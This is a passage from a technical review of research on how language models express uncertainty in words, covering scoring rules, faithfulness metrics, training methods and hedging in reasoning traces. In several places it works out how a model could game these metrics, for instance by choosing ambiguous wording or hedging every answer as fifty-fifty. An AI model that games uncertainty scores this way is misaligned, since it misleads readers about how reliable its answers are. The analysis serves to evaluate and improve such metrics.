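FD is much higher for the first group than for any other, and Yeh and colleagues report that only FD puts the four groups in the expected order. But they derived that order from the same idea as the score, so the result shows that FD works as designed, not that the order is right. FD rates a right answer that readers agree sounds doubtful as worse than a wrong answer that sounds fairly confident to some of them. The Brier score rates both wrong groups as worse than both right ones, which seems better if the aim is to avoid misleading people. The two confident groups also differ by 15 points in average reading, so agreement among readers explains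 only part of the gap between 2.93 and 0.49.

### Whether the score rewards honesty

Unlike the Brier score, FD is not proper, so expressing the true probability may not give the best expected score. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and describe FD as a diagnostic tool to use alongside calibration scores, not as a target for training.

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right and readers agree almost perfectly on what its wording means. As agreement becomes complete, FD approaches (1 − *μ*)/(2*μ*) for a right answer and *μ*/(2(1 − *μ*)) for a wrong one, where *μ* is the average reading. Wording that conveys 80% has an expected FD of 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.50, while wording that conveys 67% has a better one, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40. In general, expected FD is lowest when the expressed odds are the square root of the true odds, so a model with 4-to-1 odds of being right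 scores best by expressing 2-to-1 odds.

FD also rewards ambiguity. For the same average reading, FD is lower when readers disagree more, even if the answer is right. With an average reading of 80% and an 80% chance of being right, the expected FD is about 0.46 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.25 for Beta(0.8, 0.2). A model could almost halve its score by choosing words that people interpret very differently.

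A better scoring formula probably can't make systems report a range of probabilities honestly. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) argues that no meaningful score based on outcomes gives a system an incentive to report its distribution over probabilities honestly. An answer is only ever right or wrong. If a system's beliefs about the probability that it is right have a mean of *m*, a report that scores *R* when the answer is right and *W* when it is wrong has an expected score of *mR* + (1 − *m*)*W*. The spread of the system's beliefs doesn't appear in this expression, so it can't affect which report is best.

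Likewise, we can't tell from whether an answer is right how much readers disagree about what its wording means, so the only way to check the concentration is to compare it with ratings from real readers.

Yeh and colleagues compared their raters' scores with people's and found a correlation of about 0.85, but they didn't compare the spreads. The raters' disagreement may be a poor substitute for readers' disagreement, since Belem and colleagues found that models' interpretations of phrases vary less than people's. The human examples in the prompt may add to the problem, because their spreads are too narrow if they come from the ratings that survived Tao and colleagues' filter.

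### Rewriting answers to match a curve

Yeh and colleagues also built a system that rewrites answers to sound as confident as they should. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and keep one from the largest group.
2. Estimate confidence as a Beta distribution. The estimate can come from the answer's wording, from the model's text probabilities, or from how many samples agree. For example, 15 matching answers out of 20 give Beta(15, 5).
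3. Correct the mean with a formula fitted on questions with known answers, and leave the concentration alone.
4. Find the five hedging expressions whose curves are closest to the corrected one.
5. Have another model rewrite the answer using those expressions as a guide.

Agreement between samples worked best. On questions like those used for fitting, the largest reductions, averaged over five models, were about 58% for generalised ECE and 66% for FD. On TruthfulQA, average ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.20, while prompting the models to hedge lowered it only to 0.35. Part of that advantage comes from fitting the correction to known answers, which the prompt didn't use.

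By FD alone, answers rewritten based on agreement between samples do about as well as a simple baseline that hedges every answer with "it's fifty-fifty." The baseline's FD would be at most 0.50 per answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. The rewritten answers had an FD between 0.46 and 0.50 for all five models on both TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test.

AUROC shows that the rewritten answers are more informative than that. It rose modestly, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0, from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA, and from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

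FD and ECE can move in opposite directions. When the system used wording as its confidence estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, ECE improved from 0.152 to 0.128, while FD nearly doubled, from 0.58 to 1.12.

The same three models rated the hedging expressions for the system and then scored the rewritten answers. If they rated an expression wrongly, the system would use it in answers where it doesn't fit, and the score would not show the mistake. A fair test would use people's ratings of how confident the rewritten answers sound.

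### When one number is enough

A single value is enough for most comparisons between models. In Wang and colleagues' results, switching from means to curves changed ECE much less than switching from GPT-4o's definitions to people's, so a scorer with limited time should improve the values before fitting curves. A program that flags doubtful answers doesn't need curves either, because it has no readers who might disagree about what a phrase means.

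The spread of readings matters when the question is how many people a phrase will mislead. Suppose readers take "possibly" to mean 40% on average, and the claims it hedges are true 35% of the time. The average reading is only 5 points off, but if individual readings follow Beta(2, 3), readers are off by 17 points on average. The spread also matters when people act above some threshold, as when a doctor starts treatment for "likely" pneumonia but orders another scan for "possible" pneumonia. Finally, it can distinguish two phrases with the same ordinary ECE, since the one that readers agree on more is the safer choice.

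All these cases require ratings from individual readers. The simplest approach is then to calculate the error for each reader and report the average and the range. This needs no Beta distribution and, unlike FD, doesn't reward a model for being ambiguous.

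## Scoring hedges against how sure the model is

The scores described so far compare a model's wording with whether its answers are right. Another test compares the wording with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Under this test, a model should sound nearly certain if it would give the same answer nearly every time, and doubtful if its answers vary. Researchers call wording that passes this test "faithful".

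### Counting contradictions

To estimate internal confidence, Yona and colleagues take the model's answer, sample 20 more, and have a judge model decide which of them contradict it:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_k]$$

Here *A* is the claim in the original answer, *A*ₖ is the claim in extra answer *k*, and *K* is the number of extra answers. On 100 examples, the judge's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from the researchers' labels.

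Suppose a model says that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. In ten further samples, eight agree and two contradict it by naming Nouadhibou, so the model's internal confidence is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the model had wrongly answered Nouadhibou and eight of the ten samples had agreed.

Small differences in the counting rules can change this number:

- **Samples that don't address the claim.** In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues count such a sample as half a contradiction. If seven samples agree, two disagree and one is off topic, their confidence is 0.75, compared with 0.8 under the formula above.
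- **Refusals.** Eikema and colleagues tell their judge that a refusal contradicts nothing. If three samples say Nouakchott, two say Nouadhibou and five decline to answer, confidence is still 0.8, although only three of the five actual answers agree.
- **Hedged samples.** A judge may read "It's almost impossible that it's Nouakchott" as a contradiction of "It's Nouakchott". Eikema and colleagues have the judge remove the hedges before comparing, because both sentences put forward the same city.

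*MetaFaith* used beam search, which keeps the most probable texts instead of drawing texts at random. The share of those texts that agree with an answer may therefore differ from how often the model would give that answer in ordinary use.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the model's rate of agreement. If eight of ten agree, the 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, and if 16 of 20 agree, it is still 58% to 92%. Even a model whose hedges exactly matched its true rate of agreement would therefore differ from the estimate on most questions.

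### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues score an answer by the gap between its perceived confidence, which they get from the decisiveness prompt, and the model's internal confidence:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of claims in the answer, usually one for a short factual question. If the model's internal confidence is 0.8 and the judge gives plain statements a perceived confidence of 1, "It's Nouakchott" scores 0.8. At the same internal confidence, "It's very likely Nouakchott" scores 0.95 if "very likely" means 85%, and "It's possibly Nouakchott" scores 0.66 if "possibly" means 46%. The score penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

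Averaging this score over all answers would favor models whose internal confidence is usually high. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.25 on 10 others, and never hedges. Its average score is 0.88, even though it didn't hedge the 10 answers that it would usually contradict.

Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average the bin scores with equal weight. The ten doubtful answers now count as much as the other 90. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 if it has answers in every bin, however many of its answers have high internal confidence.

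They describe 0.5 as the baseline both for always answering decisively and for choosing a level of decisiveness at random. But other strategies that ignore internal confidence do much better. If internal confidence is spread evenly within each bin, the scores are:

| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.50 |
| 0% or 100%, chosen by coin toss | 0.50 |
| Any level from 0% to 100%, chosen at random | 0.67 |
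| Always "I think it's" (63%) | 0.73 |
| Always 50% | 0.75 |

A model could thus raise its cMFG from 0.50 to 0.75 by adding "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer. With 20 samples per question, even a perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.93 because of sampling error. Only scores well above 0.75 therefore show a clear match between wording and internal confidence, and a lower score needs other evidence, such as the correlation between the two.

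### What prompting achieved

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, so their cMFG scores had to be close to 0.5, and they ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked for hedges, Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also included examples.

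Even 0.70 is lower than a model would score by starting every answer with "I think it's". Yona and colleagues also plotted perceived confidence against internal confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt. The correlation was weak, which is better evidence of misplaced hedges than the score is.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including math and science questions. When the models weren't asked to hedge, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Liu and colleagues then tried four ways of asking for hedges and kept the best one for each model and dataset, which raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

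They had more success with prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Their best type of prompt told the model that it was highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions, so the result would not depend on one phrasing. Across datasets, average cMFG was up to 0.24 higher than with a simple request for hedges, and accuracy stayed about the same. People preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons.

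Liu and colleagues also removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging advice. These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works:

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Advice and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
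| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The hedging advice by itself produced between half and three-quarters of each gain. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, so the models could have reached them by hedging most answers moderately, without becoming better at telling which answers they were unsure of.

Some of the lower scores in *MetaFaith* can't come from poor hedging alone. If a model's answers are spread evenly over all ten confidence bins, the worst possible wording, which expresses 0% confidence whenever the model is fairly sure and 100% whenever it is not, still scores 0.25. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up claims. A score that low is possible only if the model's internal confidence covers just part of the scale, or if the calculation counts empty bins as zero.

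The same problem affects the claim that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can harm faithfulness. Two of the three methods Liu and colleagues tried lowered cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29, mostly below that minimum. The third, temperature scaling, usually made little difference or helped.

### Whether a model is consistent by its own standards

A model might fail these tests only because it uses words differently from people. Liu and Cohan therefore looked for consistent patterns in how 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used words on 11 datasets.

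A marker's value is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contain it, calculated separately for each model and dataset. Liu and Cohan used seven measures to check whether these values predicted the model's confidence in new answers, stayed the same on other datasets, and differed from marker to marker.

The table shows the main results for the five models for which they published a short comparison with and without plain statements. "Error" is the average gap between a marker's value and the internal confidence of new sentences that contain it. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the markers' values within a dataset, divided by their average. The last two columns show how well the ranking of markers on one dataset matches the ranking on another, where 1 is the same order:

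| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Ranking, all wordings | Ranking, no plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

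A marker's value shifts between tasks. For all 13 models, the error was larger on other datasets than on the same dataset, rising from about 12 points to 20 on average. Part of the shift depends on how difficult the dataset is. For seven models, the correlation between a marker's value and the model's accuracy across datasets was above 0.6. The earlier study of marker accuracy found a similar pattern.

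The values are also close together. Spread ranged from 0.08 for the two Gemini 3 models to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-32B's spread was 0.17, which would mean a standard deviation of only 12 points if its markers had an average value of 70%. The values that people give "almost certain", "probable" and "possible" in Duan and colleagues' table (92%, 68% and 46%) have a spread of 0.27. By that standard, the Gemini 3 models' markers are very close together, but Llama 3.1 8B's are not.

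Larger models tended to have smaller errors but more crowded markers. Both could have the same cause, since a model that nearly always repeats its answers will have values near 100% for every marker. Liu and Cohan argue that a narrow range of confidence isn't the explanation, because internal confidence usually ran from 0 to 1 within a task. But one very inconsistent answer is enough to extend the range down to 0, so the range doesn't show how many answers were near 1. Within the crowded band, larger models' markers tended to form several distinct clusters.

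When plain statements were counted as a marker, the ranking of a model's markers had a correlation across datasets of 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models. This suggests that a model's markers keep their order even when their values change. But without plain statements, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Simple arithmetic explains how one wording can have such an effect. Suppose plain statements always have the highest internal confidence, and the order of the other markers is completely random on each dataset. With *k* other markers, the average rank correlation is

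$$\frac{3}{k+2}$$

If a model is always surest of the answers it states plainly, but its hedges fall in random order, the rank correlation averages 0.6 with three hedges and 0.3 with eight. A high correlation may therefore show only that models are surer of plain answers than of hedged ones, and not that "probably" reliably signals more confidence than "possibly".

Qwen3-1.7B is the exception, since its correlation stayed at about 0.78 without plain statements. So a stable order is possible even without a large model.

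Random error in rare markers is probably not the main problem. Liu and Cohan repeated the analysis for five models using only markers that appeared at least 100 times, and the overall pattern held.

They also tried the metacognitive prompt from *MetaFaith* on four models. It reduced the spread of marker values for all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt that helped models match their hedges to their confidence should have moved the values further apart. This fits the suspicion that some of the gain in cMFG comes from hedging more answers in much the same way.

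### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues tried to train a model to match its hedges to its confidence, using a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradicted it. They used their nine-step phrase table to choose a hedge, had another model work it into the sentence, and trained the original model on the hedged answers. An answer with a confidence of 0.85, for example, became "It is very likely that...". The method doesn't require an answer key, because the hedge depends only on the model's own samples.

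Training raised cMFG for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on new PopQA questions. Asking the untrained model to hedge gave a score of 0.58. The trained model did almost as well on two other question sets, Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77). Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions.

These scores are only a little above 0.75, the score for calling every answer fifty-fifty, but the trained model did vary its hedges. Of its PopQA answers, 54% contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", and another 19% contained "unlikely" or "somewhat doubtful". One example is "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge may match the model's confidence, but a person who asked who directed the film would read this as saying who didn't. Such an answer would count as correct in the accuracy figures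 if it contained the right name, even after "It is impossible that".

The phrase table also makes the result harder to interpret, because it both sets the training target and shapes the score. In the table, "unlikely" covers 20–30%, and the prompt for the judge (GPT-5) includes an example in which "unlikely" scores 0.3. Eikema and colleagues checked the judge against 100 answers, but they had labeled those answers themselves using the same correspondences. When they trained the model with a different set of phrases, cMFG was 0.80, but they had also put the new phrases into the judge's examples.

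So the gain shows that the model learned to predict its own consistency and to express the prediction in phrases the judge had examples for, but not that readers would infer the same numbers. The table is a reasonable guess at how readers would interpret the phrases, since it comes from surveys of people, but testing it would require new readers to rate the finished answers. The comparison with the untrained model is also uneven, because that model used phrases like "I cannot confirm this with absolute certainty", for which the judge had no example.

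Eikema and colleagues also trained a model to predict its internal confidence as a number instead of a phrase. It scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on the other two sets. This is better evidence that the model learned something real about its confidence, because a phrase table can't inflate the scores.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate the number from the words. In the first stage, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence and earns a reward for matching its internal confidence:

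$$r=1-(c-g)^2$$

Here *c* is the score the model writes and *g* is its internal confidence. A sentence with a score of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.5 earns 0.84. The model also earns smaller rewards for correct answers and for scores that match accuracy, which discourage it from improving faithfulness by getting worse at either.

In the metacognitive feedback step, the model also predicts how faithful its scores are, and training gives more weight to good answers for which that prediction is accurate. If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual share of faithful sentences is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + (1 − 0.4²) = 1.84, while a perfect prediction gives 2. In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

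The researchers report a revised score, cMFG\*, because cMFG handles empty bins badly. Suppose a model's internal confidence is always between 0.6 and 1 and its wording matches that confidence perfectly. If the six empty bins below 0.6 each count as 0.5, the model's cMFG is only 0.7. The revised score uses groups with equal numbers of answers, weights each group by the width of the range it covers, and ignores confidence levels that the model never reaches.

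This correction creates a new problem, since a model with the same narrow range would score about 0.8 by never hedging and 0.9 by always expressing 80% confidence. Scores for models with different ranges are therefore hard to compare. These are the averages over ten datasets:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
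| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so two small models with special training beat much larger models without it. The trained Llama model's words scored 0.12 higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on cMFG\*, but 0.30 higher on ordinary cMFG.

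As with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the numerical results are the most convincing, because they compare a stated number with internal confidence and need no phrase table. The results for words are again partly circular, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both writes the hedges and judges how confident they sound, with a prompt that borrows examples from Eikema and colleagues. As with Yeh and colleagues' rewriting system, the score would not show whether the model reads a phrase differently from how people do.

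With the metacognitive feedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.83, but part of this gain may come from fixing broken output. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning often produced gibberish. For Llama 3.1 8B, where ordinary training worked well, the gain was 0.07.

They also stress that the method works on ten datasets after training on PopQA alone. But before the reinforcement learning, they had trained each model on 200 questions from each of the ten datasets, with the model's internal confidence as the label. Without that step, Qwen3-8B's average falls to about 0.69, while Llama 3.1 8B still reaches about 0.8. So there is good evidence that the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks for Llama, but only weak evidence for Qwen.

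### When a model is consistently wrong

The main objection to all these scores is that a model can be perfectly faithful and still mislead readers. Suppose a model's answers to 80 of 100 questions stay the same in every sample, and it states all 80 without hedging. Its wording matches its internal confidence, so each of these answers gets a faithfulness score of 1. But if only 60 of them are correct, readers who take an unhedged answer to be 95% likely to be right will expect 76 correct answers.

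Expressing 75% confidence in those answers would give readers an accurate impression of how reliable they are, but would lower the faithfulness score to 0.75. Matching hedges to accuracy conflicts with matching them to the model's certainty whenever the model consistently gives a false answer.

Eikema and colleagues accept that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. They argue that hedging and accuracy are separate problems. A hedge can reflect only the uncertainty the model has, and if the model learned a misconception in training, its sampled answers agree and there is no uncertainty to express. Better training or access to reliable documents should fix the misconception. Adjusting hedges to match accuracy requires correct answers, which would teach the model something new instead of revealing its existing confidence.

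This is a fair account of what a hedge can do, but it assumes that agreement between samples reflects all the information a model has about whether its answer is right. Yona and colleagues say their score could use other estimates of confidence, such as ones based on the model's internal representations. Mielke and colleagues trained a predictor for BlenderBot that used such representations, and it made the chatbot's confident answers much more accurate. Some of that improvement may have come from the graded answers used in training, but the result suggests that a model's internal representations can contain signs of error that its wording doesn't express.

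Which models score well also depends on how their confidence is estimated. Liu and colleagues chose sampling for *MetaFaith* partly because other estimates matched the models' wording poorly in early tests. A model's hedges could therefore match the confidence estimated from its samples but not another measure of its uncertainty.

The reply also doesn't help the person reading the answer, who can't tell whether an answer the model gives consistently is correct. A developer who trains for faithfulness should therefore also publish how accurate the model's most confident answers are. In the example above, that accuracy is 75%, which can't be worked out from any faithfulness score.

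## Testing whether hedged answers are less accurate

Comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers shows how reliable a hedge is as a warning. The share of wrong answers that are hedged is a separate measure. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, though people often confuse them. If a model hedges one answer in a thousand, and that answer is always wrong, its hedges are perfectly reliable warnings, but most of its wrong answers may still be unhedged.

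Figures in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) show the difference. The paper tests a system for cases where a model's own knowledge may conflict with the documents it is given. Part of the answer is an "as far as I know" claim, and the paper groups these claims by their wording:

| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: right | Llama: claims | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
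| No marker | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls as the wording gets weaker. In the last two rows combined, 64% of Qwen's hedged claims are wrong, compared with 56% of Llama's, so a hedge from Qwen is a slightly better sign of an error. But only 14% of Qwen's wrong claims are hedged, compared with 41% of Llama's, so someone who checked only the hedged claims would miss about six out of seven of Qwen's errors.

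These hedges may be more informative than a chatbot's usual ones, because the system also produces a numerical confidence with an ECE of 0.01 to 0.05. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers were right more often after a strengthener (53%) than after a hedge (32%).

### A test of spontaneous hedging

Sadi and colleagues gave their models no instruction to express doubt, and they registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. The models, all open-weight, were gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B and two versions of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). Each answered the 142 factual questions both in full and without their main subject. Leaving out refusals and requests for clarification, there were 1,169 answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

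| | Hedged answers | Wrong | Unhedged answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 96 | 61 (64%) | 602 | 212 (35%) |
| Subject missing | 104 | 67 (64%) | 367 | 178 (49%) |
| All | 200 | 128 (64.0%) | 969 | 390 (40.2%) |

So hedged answers were clearly less accurate. But the models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, along with 11.1% of their right ones. With just two groups, hedged and unhedged, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares:

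0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues' three-level coding, which treats words like "definitely" as a separate level, gives an AUROC of 0.56. This is close to chance despite the 24-point gap in error rates, because most right answers and most wrong answers contain no hedge.

One of the registered hypotheses was that "when a model is wrong it still sounds sure of itself". Sadi and colleagues report that the data support it, citing the 75.3% of wrong answers that had no hedge. Their significance test instead compared how often models hedged in wrong and right answers. Models hedged more when they were wrong (p = 0.0002), so a hedge did give some warning of an error.

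Removing the subject from the questions raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the incomplete version of a question. It was right only on the full version in 97 of these cases and only on the incomplete version in 20.

We might expect models to hedge more on questions like "Of which tribe was this chief?", where they have to guess which chief is meant. They hedged 16.4% of their right answers to such questions, compared with 8.2% otherwise. The share of wrong answers with a hedge rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). That is weak evidence of no change, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 points lower to 12 points higher.

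Hedges were less informative on incomplete questions, where users most needed them. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time on both the complete and incomplete versions, but the error rate of unhedged answers rose from 35% to 49% on the incomplete ones. The model named the subject it had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

All of these figures depend on the coding, which counts "likely" as unhedged. Suppose 40 of the unhedged wrong answers and 30 of the unhedged right ones contained "likely". Counting these as hedged would raise the share of wrong answers with a hedge from 25% to 32%, but would lower the error rate of hedged answers only from 64% to 62%. The coding therefore affects the share of errors that are hedged more than it affects how well a hedge predicts an error.

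The settings may also have reduced hedging. The system prompt included an instruction to give accurate and concise answers, and reasoning was off for the two Gemma models and at its lowest level for the other three. Hedging rates still varied between models, from 39% of wrong answers for Gemma 4 31B to about 18% for Nemotron 3 Super. Tao and colleagues also found a wide range, with an AUROC near 0.5 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.76 for GPT-5-mini under a plain prompt.

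### Wording that points the wrong way

In some tests the link between hedging and error disappears or reverses. Ulmer and colleagues tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found values of Yule's Y ranging from perfect to reversed. Besides the role-play scenarios, they asked each model 100 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, and each model's Y differed drastically between subjects.

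Small samples probably explain at least some of this range. The prompt let the models state a percentage, use a marker or do neither, so few answers may have contained a marker in some settings. If a model is right 80% of the time whatever its wording, and it hedges five answers, there is a 33% chance that all five are right. Y is then −1, a perfect reversal, if at least one answer with a strengthener is wrong.

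The list of markers may add to the problem. It counts "likely", "probable", "I believe" and nouns such as "fact" and "evidence" as strengtheners, and "may" and "controversial" as hedges. In a law question, "evidence" and "may" could easily be part of the answer itself.

Ulmer and colleagues classify "likely" as a strengthener, Sadi and colleagues put it in the plain category, and *Don't Pick a Winner* treats it as a hedge. Anyone comparing such studies should first recode the common markers in the same way. Results also vary between subjects, so a result from trivia questions may not hold for medicine or law.

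### Hedging in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. They use far more markers there than in the final answer, and they use them differently. For example, "Maybe x = 3" in the middle of a calculation may be a guess that the model is about to test, so the "maybe" may not reflect any doubt about the final answer.

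Several studies have found more hedging in reasoning traces that lead to wrong answers. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of questions, one very hard and one moderately hard. Words such as "guess", "stuck" and "hard" were the strongest signs of a wrong answer.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, turn this into a score. They count hedges and also count "verify" markers, which are phrases such as "let me check" that show the model testing its work. Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

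$$\mathrm{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}$$

where *h* is the number of hedges in the trace and *v* the number of verify markers. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, while one with six hedges and no checks scores 6. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model has followed it up. Because models phrase doubt differently, the method builds a separate list of markers for each model from 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right.

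Seven models answered three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the trace had no hedges, the answer was right in 1,330 of 1,384 cases (96.1%). About 80% of all answers were right, which implies that answers after at least one hedge were right about 75% of the time.

The pattern in traces is the reverse of the one in the final answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues. About 95% of the wrong answers followed a trace with a hedge in it, but so did about 70% of the right ones. Models hedge so often in traces that a hedge is weak evidence of a wrong answer, and the absence of hedges is more informative. They rarely hedge in final answers, so a missing hedge there is weak evidence that the answer is right.

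The ratio did about as well as other signals at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.696 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.741 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Length and stated percentage | 0.775 |
| Ratio and stated percentage | 0.790 |

The best combination was significantly better than sampling and used about a tenth of the compute. It was not significantly better than combining the stated percentage with trace length (p = 0.15). The ratio may therefore be partly a measure of length, since a short trace has less room for a hedge.

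Pandey and colleagues also reviewed the 54 answers that were marked wrong even though their traces contained no hedges. They attributed 46 of these to faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions, and correcting for them would raise the accuracy of unhedged traces to 99.4%. But they didn't review the hedged traces, where the same faults presumably caused some right answers to be marked wrong, so comparing the two groups using the corrected figure isn't fair.

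The method also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the provider shows. The providers of Claude, Grok and Gemini showed only summaries. More than half of Claude's summaries had no hedges, compared with 7 of Gemini's 775, and only four of those seven accompanied correct answers. A change in how a company summarizes reasoning could therefore change the score even if the reasoning itself stayed the same.

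Models' explanations for their answers show a similar pattern. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and give a short reason for each label. Across 30,300 labels, the reasons for wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", than the reasons for correct ones.

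But such counts can include words that don't express the model's doubt. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the teacher was "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". They treat "might" as a sign that the model doubted its label, although the word is part of the idea that the teacher was clarifying. Some labels may both involve more sentences of this kind and be harder to assign correctly.

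### Hedging after the answer is settled

If hedges in a trace reflect doubt, they should mostly appear before the model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tested this on math, logic and science questions by cutting off traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B after each sentence and making the model answer immediately.

Each model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the trace for Gemma and 43–68% of the way for gpt-oss-20b. The models often went on hedging and rechecking afterwards, but this had little effect on the answer.

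Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the jump mattered less by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it.

This is good evidence that a hedge in a trace doesn't always mean the answer is still in doubt, but weaker evidence against using hedges to predict errors. The study kept only traces in which reasoning made the model much more confident in the correct answer. It shows that models hedge needlessly before reaching correct answers, but they could still hedge more before reaching wrong ones.

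In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between wording and doubt. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the model's internal activity. On easy questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the trace revealed it. But backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. The evidence was mixed on whether they occurred at the same step as the shifts.

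A probe's early success also doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would give if stopped usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning, even though a probe could detect related information much earlier. This concern applies less to Scalena and colleagues' results, because they made the model answer at each step.

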